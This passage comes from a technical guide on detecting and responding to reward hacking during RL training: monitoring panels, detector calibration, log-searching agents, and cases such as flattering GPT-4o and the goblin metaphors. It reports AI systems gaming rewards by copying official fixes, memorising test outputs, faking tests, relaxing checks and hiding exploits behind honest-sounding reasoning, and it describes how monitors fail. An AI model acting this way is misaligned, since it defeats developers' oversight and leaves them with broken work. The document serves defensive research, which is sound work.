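Smolyanskiy and Shock then searched for a better predictor. They took 27 measurements and summarised each in four ways, which gave 108 candidates for 17 runs. With so many candidates, some will match the outcomes by luck, so they repeatedly shuffled the outcomes among the runs and recorded the best correlation each time. None of the candidates beat this standard. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with one measure of collapse, but in 12 new runs its correlations with the two measures were −0.17 and −0.09.

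A developer who picks a precursor after looking at one run faces the same risk, although a language model that exploits its reward differs from a collapsing planner. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that, on their task, the planner has to be tested by letting it land. This is a reason to count exploits in actual outputs, which measures the behaviour directly.

Even a simple count needs calibration if a program does the counting. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 2% of honest solutions from models that have not yet learned to exploit the reward. One of the two sets of honest solutions has only 187 examples, so the threshold depends on about four of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 5%. Training also changes a model's style, so a threshold based on the starting model may flag more harmless outputs later. Runs with a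 repaired reward can show the size of any increase, because the model's outputs change during those runs without it learning the exploit.

Calibration needs several such runs. If an alarm stays silent in ten clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that it goes off in fewer than 26% of clean runs. Repeating a full-sized run ten times is rarely affordable, but smaller models can help. Deng and colleagues' ten reference runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took. Smolyanskiy and Shock's results show why a threshold set on small models still has to be checked on at least one larger run.

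### A complete schedule

The following schedule is for a run of 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

| When | What the developer generates | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The fixed panel of 50, twice | 100 |
| Before training | Fresh samples on new prompts | 300 |
| Every ten steps | The fixed panel of 50 | 5,000 |
| Every ten steps | 50 fresh samples on new prompts | 5,000 |
| After each of five provisional alarms | 300 fresh samples | 1,500 |
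| Total | | 11,900 |

Running the fixed panel twice at the start shows how many results change for reasons unrelated to training. The 300 fresh samples give the normal exploit rate, including the detector's mistakes. During the run, the developer uses the paired test to compare the fixed panel's results with the starting model's, and adds the fresh samples to the cumulative sum. A *p*-value below 5%, a score above 8 or a single strange output raises a provisional alarm, which the developer confirms or dismisses using 300 more samples.

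The training run generates 256,000 rollouts, so the schedule adds 4.6% to that number. If an exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, the cumulative sum will typically pass its limit 10 to 20 steps before the exploit reaches half the outputs. Faster exploits, like the word "midnight" in Prime Intellect's stories, may leave only one checkpoint, or none, before they reach that share. A developer who expects faster exploits can check every five steps with half as many samples each time, which keeps the total number of samples the same.

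Reading the samples takes more effort than generating them. At one minute per output, a person would need 167 hours to read the 10,000 regular samples. If the person reads only the outputs that a detector flags, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, they would have about 200 harmless outputs to read, which takes a little over three hours, plus any real exploits it catches.

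## Automated detectors and how well they have done

The schedule for a 1,000-step run relies on a detector to pick out the few outputs that a person should read. A short program is enough to catch a known exploit, such as the fake `run_tests()`. Developers need a more general detector to catch an exploit that nobody has described. Researchers have tried measuring how far a model has moved from a trusted one, comparing pictures numerically, and having a language model read the outputs.

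### Distance from a trusted model

Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, a benchmark for such detectors. The detector receives an unknown agent and a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. It must classify the unknown agent as acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward. The agents come from the traffic and pandemic simulations and differ in size. One of the researchers labelled each agent by its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous agents.

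Their detectors run the unknown agent in the simulation and, at regular intervals, calculate what the trusted agent would have done in the same situation. Let *P* be the unknown agent's probabilities for the possible actions, *Q* the trusted agent's, and *M* the average of the two. The detectors use one of two distances:

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

Hellinger distance = ½ × sum over all actions of (√*P* − √*Q*)²

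The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are both zero when the two agents would act identically. Their maximums are about 0.69 and 1, respectively. In the pandemic simulation, the agent can tighten restrictions, loosen them or leave them alone. If the unknown agent's probabilities for these actions on a certain day are 70%, 5% and 25%, and the trusted agent's are 10%, 10% and 80%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21 and the Hellinger distance is 0.22.

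The detector then combines each run's distances into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table shows each detector's AUC, which is how often it scores a problematic agent above an acceptable one.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Agents (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
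| Merging traffic, speed measured on part of the road | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, politics left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%. The samples are also very small. On the bottleneck task, a score of 88.9% means the detector ranked 24 of 27 pairs correctly, and all 27 pairs draw on the same three acceptable agents.

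In the pandemic simulation, the range did far better than the mean. This may be because the problematic agents differed from the trusted one mainly in imposing restrictions early, so the few unusual days barely changed a 200-day average. But a developer facing an unknown exploit can't know in advance which summary statistic will work best.

A developer can apply the same method to text by feeding a checkpoint's output to the starting model and comparing the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. Since both models process the same text, this avoids the problem of fixed-seed answers diverging. The mean difference would again be a poor summary for an exploit that depends on a few tokens, such as those that begin a second function.

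A larger problem is that distance from the starting model does not distinguish improvement from cheating. Suppose a starting model fails 80% of programming problems, solves 10% and fakes the tests on 10%. One training run raises the share it solves to 40%, and another raises the share it fakes to 40%. On these three outcomes, both models end up at a Hellinger distance of 0.07 from the starting model. Real improvement also requires a model to move away from its starting point. When He and colleagues trained an image generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, its accuracy rose from 1% to 38%.

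Like Pan and colleagues' other results, Polynomaly compares finished agents of different sizes, so it does not show whether the distance would rise at a useful time during a single run.

### Automatic distances for pictures

A developer can use a fixed-seed panel of pictures to measure several kinds of change separately. The following procedure uses eight seeds per prompt and an encoder such as DreamSim, trained to match people's judgments of which pictures look alike.

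1. Before training, generate the panel with the starting model and save the pictures.
2. At each checkpoint, generate the same prompts with the same seeds.
3. *Change per seed:* measure the distance between each picture and the starting model's picture for the same prompt and seed, then take the average.
4. *Similarity across seeds:* for each prompt, calculate the diversity of its eight pictures (the average distance between them) as a share of the starting model's.
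5. *Disagreement between reward models:* for each picture, find the share of the starting model's pictures that it beats on the training reward. Subtract the average share that it beats on outside reward models.
6. If any of these numbers leaves the range seen in earlier healthy runs, look at the pictures that contribute most to it.

Step 5 adapts He and colleagues' suspicion score, which ranks each picture against others from the same batch. The original score can find the strangest pictures in a batch, but it can't show a trend. Without ties, the ranks in any batch average about one half on every reward model, so the average suspicion is always zero. Ranking against the starting model's pictures instead lets the average change from one checkpoint to the next.

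Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe a shortcut for step 4. If every encoding has length 1, the program doesn't need to compare the pictures pair by pair. It can average the encodings and measure the length of the result. For *n* pictures,

average distance between pictures = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − length²)

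With eight pictures and an average encoding of length 0.9, the distance is 0.22. If all eight pictures have the same encoding, the length is 1 and the distance is zero.

Change per seed can exaggerate how much a model has changed. Suppose training only shuffles the seeds, so that each one now gives a picture that used to come from another. Every pair looks different, but the model still produces the same range of pictures. One of the measures Passaro and colleagues use, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets as wholes:

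drift = average distance between a new and an old picture − ½ × average distance between two new pictures − ½ × average distance between two old pictures

The drift is close to zero for the shuffled seeds. It rises if the model adopts a new style or produces only one kind of picture.

Passaro and colleagues compared their models on 64 pictures per prompt, using the same 64 seeds for every model. At equal rewards, their method gave up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift than training with a standard penalty. Diversity and drift therefore contain information that the reward does not. Passaro and colleagues use these measures as penalties in training, and He and colleagues use disagreement to choose which pictures to penalise. Neither group tested its measures as an alarm, with a threshold, a false alarm rate and a lead time.

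Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several rewards and tracked eight scores during training. When the reward was an object detector, its score rose steadily while scores for human preference and aesthetic quality fell. When the reward was a human preference model, the pattern reversed, and scores for matching the prompt fell. A developer comparing the curves would have seen the scores diverge during training, although Hong and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm.

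Hong and colleagues' results also show when disagreement fails. All the rewards, including a combination of two, led to pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. They then paired 202 structurally sound pictures with faulty ones for the same prompts and recorded how often each reward model preferred the sound one, counting a tie as half.

| Reward model | Prefers the sound picture |
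|---|---|
| Detector built for structural faults | 80% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 58% |
| Human preference (HPS) | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 42% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 39% |

He and colleagues used two outside models, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The aesthetic predictor gave the faulty picture the higher score in 118 of the 202 pairs, so adding it to a panel could hide this kind of exploit. The best detector is a small vision-language model. Hong and colleagues refined its instructions automatically on about 200 labelled pictures, which took little work, but somebody first had to notice the faults.

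Reward models for text have the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), training against a group of reward models made one surface pattern appear in about half of all outputs, because the models in the group all rewarded it. The researchers' explanation is that such groups underestimate their uncertainty about outputs very unlike their training data, and exploits are often outputs of this kind.

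### A judge that compares two pictures

Unlike a distance metric, a vision-language model can describe how a picture has changed. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that their fine-tuned generator drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. Because it is hard to tell from one picture how much realism is too much, their vision-language judge compares the new picture with one the starting model made for the same prompt, and decides whether the new one is more photorealistic. It judges each pair in both orders because such models tend to favour a picture for its position.

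The faults the judge should look for also depend on the prompt. Photorealism is a fault in a cartoon but not in a photograph, so a language model first identifies which faults would matter for each prompt. When Ban and colleagues left out this step, the finished model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 63% when they included it. With a different reward model, the step made almost no difference.

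This approach suits a fixed-seed panel because a matching layout makes style changes easier to isolate. However, Ban and colleagues wrote their questions after examining 205 failures of a trained checkpoint. They also used the verdicts to withhold reward during training, so their results measure the final model's quality, not how early the judge could have given a warning.

### An agent that searches the training log

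For text, Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a detector that is not told which exploit to look for. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model with tools for reading outputs, running Python and recording hypotheses. It works from a log of each output with its prompt, training step, score and marking criteria. The log omits the true reward and any information about the planted exploit.

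In successful searches, the agent follows roughly the same steps as a careful human auditor:

1. It samples outputs from the beginning, middle and end of training.
2. It looks for something that has become more common, such as answers that end with "feel free" to ask more.
3. It counts that feature at several steps to find where the rise began.
4. It examines the steps around the rise more closely and reports an onset with evidence.

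Comparing answers over time is essential because a single answer with a friendly ending looks normal. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on six runs with known onsets, each given as an interval to allow for different thresholds. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which received the same log but none of the specialised tools. They also compared it with a simpler monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, and judges each step separately. All three detectors in the table use Qwen3.5-plus as their underlying model.

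| Exploit | Onset and interval | Detection agent | Coding agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Particular phrases, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| Friendly closing remarks, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
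| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 217 on three runs |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its total error came from the fixed format, which spread so slowly that the step at which it began is debatable. With a different Qwen model, the agent's total error was 167 steps. Coding agents based on three Claude models had total errors of 269 to 420 steps.

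The totals may overstate how much the specialised tools matter. More than half of the Qwen coding agent's error came from the run with particular words. On the other five runs combined, it was off by 94 steps and the detection agent by 104. However, the detection agent missed the onset intervals by 11 steps in total, compared with 80 for the coding agent.

The step-by-step monitor's failures are easier to interpret because it could not compare early outputs with late ones. Showing it the scores as well did not help, since that version also missed three runs. The monitor's results typically varied by about 160 steps when the researchers repeated the test, compared with about eight for the detection agent. Its alert for self-praise 146 steps before onset is therefore weak evidence that it can give early warning.

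Reading a model's reasoning is not enough in general either. Duzan and Stickland (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that monitors often miss influences the model does not state there.

The detection agent was less reliable at explaining reward exploitation than at identifying when it began. For self-praise on health questions, the version that uses the other Qwen model placed the onset only one step too early but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who trusted that explanation might repair the wrong part of the reward, so a person should read the evidence before changing anything.

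### Why this is not yet an early warning

The detection agent searches the log of a finished run. When it looks for the first signs of self-praise at step 478, it also has access to later outputs that are full of self-praise. A developer at step 478 would have only the first few examples. Even with the whole log, the agent placed the onset too late in four of the six runs.

Wang and colleagues' tests with limited tool calls suggest that the agent depends heavily on obvious late examples. With very few calls, it dated the onset of self-praise on instructions to near the end of training, when the exploit was already saturated. An earlier version of the agent, using a different model, compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the particular-words run. It recognised the exploit but dated it to the final step, 631, instead of step 116.

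A developer could run the agent again at every checkpoint, using only the log so far. One search used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents, so 100 searches would cost around five dollars. False alarms are a more serious concern than cost. All six test runs contained an exploit, so the results do not show how often the agent would report one in a clean run. Training always makes some features more common, so an agent looking for an exploit will usually find something to report.

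If the agent worked during training, it could be useful even though it raises its alarm at onset or slightly later, because onset in these runs comes well before the exploit dominates. Exploits that spread quickly, such as using particular phrases on health questions, would still leave little time to respond.

### Describing what changed in words

A language model can also compare just two checkpoints and list the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this on pairs of finished models. Their method has four steps:

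1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, and have a language model note the differences between each pair of answers.
2. Group similar notes together.
3. Summarise each group as one hypothesis, such as "gives dangerous advice".
4. Decide which of the two models the hypothesis describes.

They then check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge decides which model's answer fits the description better, or that neither does:

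frequency = share of answer pairs to which the hypothesis applies

accuracy = share of those pairs in which it points to the right model

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 pairs. At that rate, a panel of 50 outputs would contain about two such cases on average, and none 18% of the time, so the grouping step would have very few examples to group. The 300 fresh samples used to confirm an alarm would contain about ten, so the method is better used at that stage.

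The method also detected a large drop in the length of the fine-tuned model's answers, from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Most developers would care more about the dangerous advice, though it was far rarer. Written descriptions let developers prioritize one change over the other, whereas a distance measure would combine both in one number.

The method can miss a behaviour completely. In another model, fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, it found only side effects, such as shorter and less accurate answers, because the assumption hardly ever showed in answers to these general prompts. Kempf and colleagues do not recommend the method as a safety audit on its own, and they suggest choosing prompts that suit the behaviour of interest. For an unknown exploit, that means using prompts from the training environment, where the exploit earns its reward.

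*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar method in which the language model also estimates how much more often one model shows each behaviour than the other. Developers can check such estimates by counting, as Kempf and colleagues did for two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method had reported more tables in the newer version, and a text search confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

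### Detectors designed to run during training

A few methods can be used while a model is still training. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that tracking outputs or KL divergence is not enough. It describes evaluator stress tests, which make controlled changes to the model's outputs and measure how the score responds. For example, a developer could delete the self-praise from an answer and score it again. If the score drops although the content is the same, the reward has a flaw that the model could exploit. The developer still has to choose what to change. The survey also describes the Cluster Separation Index, which flags outputs whose internal representations lie far from those in the reward model's training data.

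Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into recurring features, could give developers a list of things to track without requiring them to name an exploit. If a developer trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, feature 500 at one step does not correspond to feature 500 at the next. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids this by training one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together. Each feature can then be compared throughout the run, but the developer has to wait until the checkpoints exist. Nghiem and colleagues train theirs only on the starting model, so it is ready before fine-tuning begins, but it may have no feature for something the model learns later.

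### Public checkpoints for testing detectors

To measure lead time properly, researchers can show a detector one checkpoint at a time and keep the later ones hidden. Public checkpoints let different groups do this on the same runs. The UK AI Security Institute has released checkpoints, sample rollouts and code from its attempt to reproduce an Anthropic study of reward exploitation. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems, using test software with the same three loopholes as in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

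The experiments include several cases that would test an alarm well:

- *Runs without a loophole.* The researchers repeated the training with the exploits disabled, so any alarm for those exploits would be false.
- *Runs that never take off.* When only earlier training documents described the exploits, both Olmo models learned to use them and both GPT-OSS models did not.
- *An exploit that disappears.* One run of the larger Olmo model learned to exploit the tests and then stopped.
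- *Misleading reasoning.* With a KL penalty, models learned to exploit the tests while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. This would test monitors that rely on reasoning.

The team measured broader misbehaviour at every checkpoint in only one run, with the smaller Olmo model. In the other runs, it measured misbehaviour at one checkpoint just after exploitation peaked, which is too late to test an early warning. Olmo's developers also publish checkpoints from each stage of the models' ordinary training, and researchers could use these to measure how often a detector raises an alarm when no loophole has been planted.

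Wang and colleagues have released the code for their planted exploits. Hong and colleagues have released their code for image generators, as have Passaro and colleagues. A developer can use any of these releases to repeat the training and save as many checkpoints as the test needs.

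## What a fixed panel misses and what to do after an alarm

A detector can find an exploit only in the outputs it reads, so premise 2 depends on whether the panel gives the model the same opportunities to exploit the reward as training does. Premise 5 requires that the developer's response to an alarm not make the next alarm less trustworthy.

### Exploits that need more than a prompt

Many models now train as agents that read files, run commands and edit code over many turns. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an exploit that depends on this. A model asked to fix a bug in the web framework Django used `git show` to look up the official fix in the project's version history, then changed the faulty function and checked the result. In another task, it copied working code from a leftover build directory.

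Suppose a developer trains a model on such repairs but builds the panel from the task descriptions alone. On the panel, the model reads the description and the faulty function, then writes a corrected function in a single answer. It can't run commands and has no version history to search. The table uses an assumed success rate of 20% for the model's honest attempts in both settings. In training, the log-odds of copying the fix rise by 0.1 per step from a starting rate of 0.1%.

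| Step | Training rollouts that copy the fix | Training rollouts that pass the tests | Panel outputs that copy the fix | Panel outputs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50 | 13% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 80 | 75% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

More panel samples would not help, because the exploit is impossible on the panel. The only clue is that training scores climb while panel scores stay flat. That gap is worth investigating, but it would also appear if the model were learning to use its tools as intended.

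A missing line of text can have the same effect. If a panel used Deng and colleagues' programming problems without the line that mentions `run_tests()`, the model would have little reason to write a fake version of that function.

For an agent, each panel item should therefore include a saved copy of the files, version history, tools and grader, and every checkpoint should start from that copy. Small mismatches can matter a lot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a kind of fixed panel that OpenAI uses between releases, in which a new model writes the next response to the openings of real ChatGPT conversations. One behaviour it tracks is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1,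 where it first appeared, but for GPT-5.4 it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause of the error, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own conversations, which removed any difference in prompts. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

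Some tools depend on websites and services that keep changing, so a developer can't just save a copy. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a second model to pick the real session from each pair of real and imitated ones. At first the second model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

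Realistic items also make it harder for a model to recognise the panel as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions, it labelled about 99% to 100% of conventional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Even a realistic panel may contain few loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three leading models, explicitly told to look for exploits, found them in 22% of 1,860 tasks. At that rate, a panel of 50 random tasks would include about 11 exploitable ones, and each loophole might appear only once.

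### Reading the training rollouts

Developers can also look for exploits in the training rollouts, which come with the right tools, files and grader. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe doing this while training teams of AI agents in 147 environments. They checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days and made 305 fixes during the run. They report finding many types of exploit in rollouts before anyone found them by reviewing the code.

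Their audits searched for suspicious commands, but they also used the scores:

- *Many sessions with exactly the same score* often mean that a constant answer earns credit. In one environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format. Printing "error" for every test program scored 28.74, three quarters of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.
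- *The three best sessions in each environment* received a closer check, in which the team rebuilt the submitted program and examined what it did.

There are also far more training rollouts than panel outputs. *MiMo-V2.6* reports about 25,000 rollouts per step, so an exploit in 1% of them would produce about 250 examples at every step, while a panel of 50 outputs would usually contain none.

Rates from training rollouts are harder to compare over time. Zarov and colleagues' system chose an environment more often when the agents' scores in it were changing quickly. If those environments were the ones with loopholes, the overall exploit rate would rise even if the model's behaviour in each environment stayed the same. A fixed panel avoids this problem, but only for environments that exist when the developer builds it. Zarov and colleagues added new environments during the run. A developer who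 does the same can add matching panel items and run them on earlier checkpoints.

The panel is also better for seeing declines in quality that are hard to notice in any single output. In some of the MiMo developers' runs, models increasingly wrote code that hid errors, relaxed checks or handled cases nobody had asked about, which made the tests more likely to pass. Comparing patches for the same bug from an early and a late checkpoint would show this change more clearly than comparing patches for different bugs.

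Training rollouts cannot show how the model behaves on prompts that training never uses. This limitation mattered in one of two well-known cases at OpenAI.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

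OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

A fixed panel would probably have shown the change if it had included suitable prompts, such as a user announcing an impulsive plan or asking for praise for a weak business idea. Testers could have compared answers from before and after the update and counted how often the model mentioned a drawback, which would have been stronger evidence than a feeling that something was off.

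The panel would still have needed a suitable detector. Users liked the flattering answers, so a judge trained on user ratings might have scored the change as an improvement. A panel of single questions could also have understated the problem, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how conversations with users develop over time. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the panel would have needed to run on the combined model.

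### The goblins

The second case is harmless but more instructive. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality added instructions to be playful to the start of the conversation, and the reward for following them tended to favour answers with creature words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

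The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If a developer had drawn 64 panel prompts at random from ChatGPT's traffic, one or two would have used the Nerdy instructions on average, and there is a 20% chance that none would have. It is safer to give each set of instructions used in training its own group of panel prompts, however few users choose it.

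OpenAI later counted the creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Training rollouts with the instructions could not have shown this spread. Detecting it would take a panel that also samples without them, and enough samples. Suppose the share of answers mentioning goblins doubled from 4% to 8% with the instructions and from 0.05% to 0.1% without them. With 300 samples of each kind, the count with the instructions would rise from about 12 to 24, while the samples without them would probably contain no goblins at either checkpoint.

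Someone would also have had to notice the increase in goblins. A person reading outputs one at a time might see nothing wrong, because one goblin in an answer can be charming. A program comparing word frequencies between checkpoints could have flagged the increase without knowing which word to look for. A person would still have had to interpret the results, because OpenAI found that raccoons and pigeons were part of the same habit but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

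Any panel developers can design will miss some failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some problems appear only under the full range of real use, and describes finding them from how users respond.

### Where to restart

After a confirmed alarm, the developer should pause the run, since a fast exploit can become dominant while people discuss it. The next step is to find out which part of the reward is responsible. OpenAI did this for the goblins by comparing training outputs for the same task:

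effect of a feature = average reward of outputs with it − average reward of outputs without it

The Nerdy reward showed a positive effect for creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. Repeating this calculation for each component of a reward can narrow down the source of other exploits.

The developer then has to choose a checkpoint from which to restart. The last one whose panel showed no exploit may be too late. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, an exploit that the panel missed at 1% of outputs would reach half of all outputs in 46 steps, while one starting at 0.01% would take 92. The extra time matters if the repair leaves a similar loophole open.

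A precursor is a reason to go back to an even earlier checkpoint. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, exploitation returned quickly after training with the true reward, and the model could explain the exploits throughout. A checkpoint from before the model learned to recognise gaps in the tests would not have this head start. Broader behaviour may be affected too. Across the experiment's checkpoints, the joint score explained 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and it began to rise about 45 steps before the rate of those answers did. Both rise during training, so the link may not be causal, but it suggests that a model's behaviour outside coding can change before anything looks wrong.

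In that run, the first of the three components passed its threshold at step 27, and the published sorting example shows an exploit at step 40. If checkpoints are saved every ten steps, the cautious choice is the one from step 20. A developer might accept step 30, because the first component to rise was judging whether a program is correct, which is useful in itself.

Restarting from step 20 gives up real progress, since the share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100. But when Beigi and colleagues switched to the true reward at step 180, the share of correct solutions recovered to nearly 49% within 80 steps, so the later restart looks just as good on performance alone. The argument for restarting earlier depends on what the model retains, and the experiment does not show how much an earlier start would help because all the branches started at step 180.

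Restoring old weights is not enough if the exploit has already entered the training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) warns that exploits can contaminate fine-tuning data, and its developers exclude confirmed cases. A developer who rolls back should also discard any unused rollouts, because many systems generate them ahead of training.

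### Repairing the reward

After a narrow repair, agents often find another route to the same exploit. Zarov and colleagues removed later versions of the code from one environment's version history so that agents could no longer find the official fix there. In a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

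Another of their environments asked agents to write a compiler. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for all the public test programs, then stored them in a table. The environment already changed variable names and spacing to prevent this, but the agent's lookup ignored those differences. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, when the best honest score was 289. Deeper changes to the programs defeated 98.6% of the lookups. Generating new test programs for every submission solves the problem completely, because it leaves nothing to memorise. Zarov and colleagues also recommend checking that worthless answers, such as an empty file or the same verdict every time, score about zero.

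A repair that works at first can fail later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new agents trained on repaired rewards performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and a pandemic. But the insulin agents got worse when they trained for much longer than the agents used to develop the repair. A developer therefore needs to keep running the panel long after the step where the first alarm went off.

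The developer can change the training recipe as well as the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a training set with easier problems can reduce exploitation. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify the prompts that contributed most to exploitation, and acting on this information delayed its onset in real training runs.

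After the restart, leaving the old loophole open in the panel's copy of the environment is useful because the panel will show whether the model would still use it. This does not reinforce the exploit, because panel outputs earn no reward.

### Keeping the panel independent

A fixed panel only works if it stays out of training. Its prompts can enter the training data by accident, especially if the developer draws both from the same collection. The panel will then overstate how common an exploit is elsewhere if training rewarded it on those prompts, or understate it if training included corrected answers to them. Beigi and colleagues avoided this by dividing their programming problems by identification number, with 3,200 for training and separate sets of about 450 for developing the questions, testing checkpoints and the final evaluation. Panel outputs need the same separation, or they could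 end up in a later model's fine-tuning data.

Penalising whatever the detector flags also carries a risk, because training against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. Baker and colleagues found this in 2025, and Wong and colleagues confirmed it in 2026. The MiMo developers accept this risk when they withhold the reward from confirmed exploits. They report a low exploit rate, but that rate can't include exploits their audits missed.

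Keeping the panel out of the reward avoids this kind of direct pressure. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an invented example. Suppose only 10 out of 100 training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones pass. If the developer uses the test only to reject finished models and tries another method after each failure, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If passing the test is part of the training objective, the chance is probably still about 10%, according to the post, because training can make a misaligned model pass.

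The advantage shrinks when the test is weak or good methods are rare. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting failures raises the chance of getting an aligned model to 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already include many rough measures of alignment, and argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve. A panel fairly clearly belongs in reserve, since its purpose is to measure what the reward misses.

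Even a panel held in reserve loses value each time the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all exploit the reward in 5% of outputs. With 64 independent samples from each, there is a 53% chance that at least one checkpoint will show no exploits, and the developer would pick that one. Repeated repairs create the same problem, because a repair that moves the exploit to tasks outside the panel looks as good on the panel as one that removes it.

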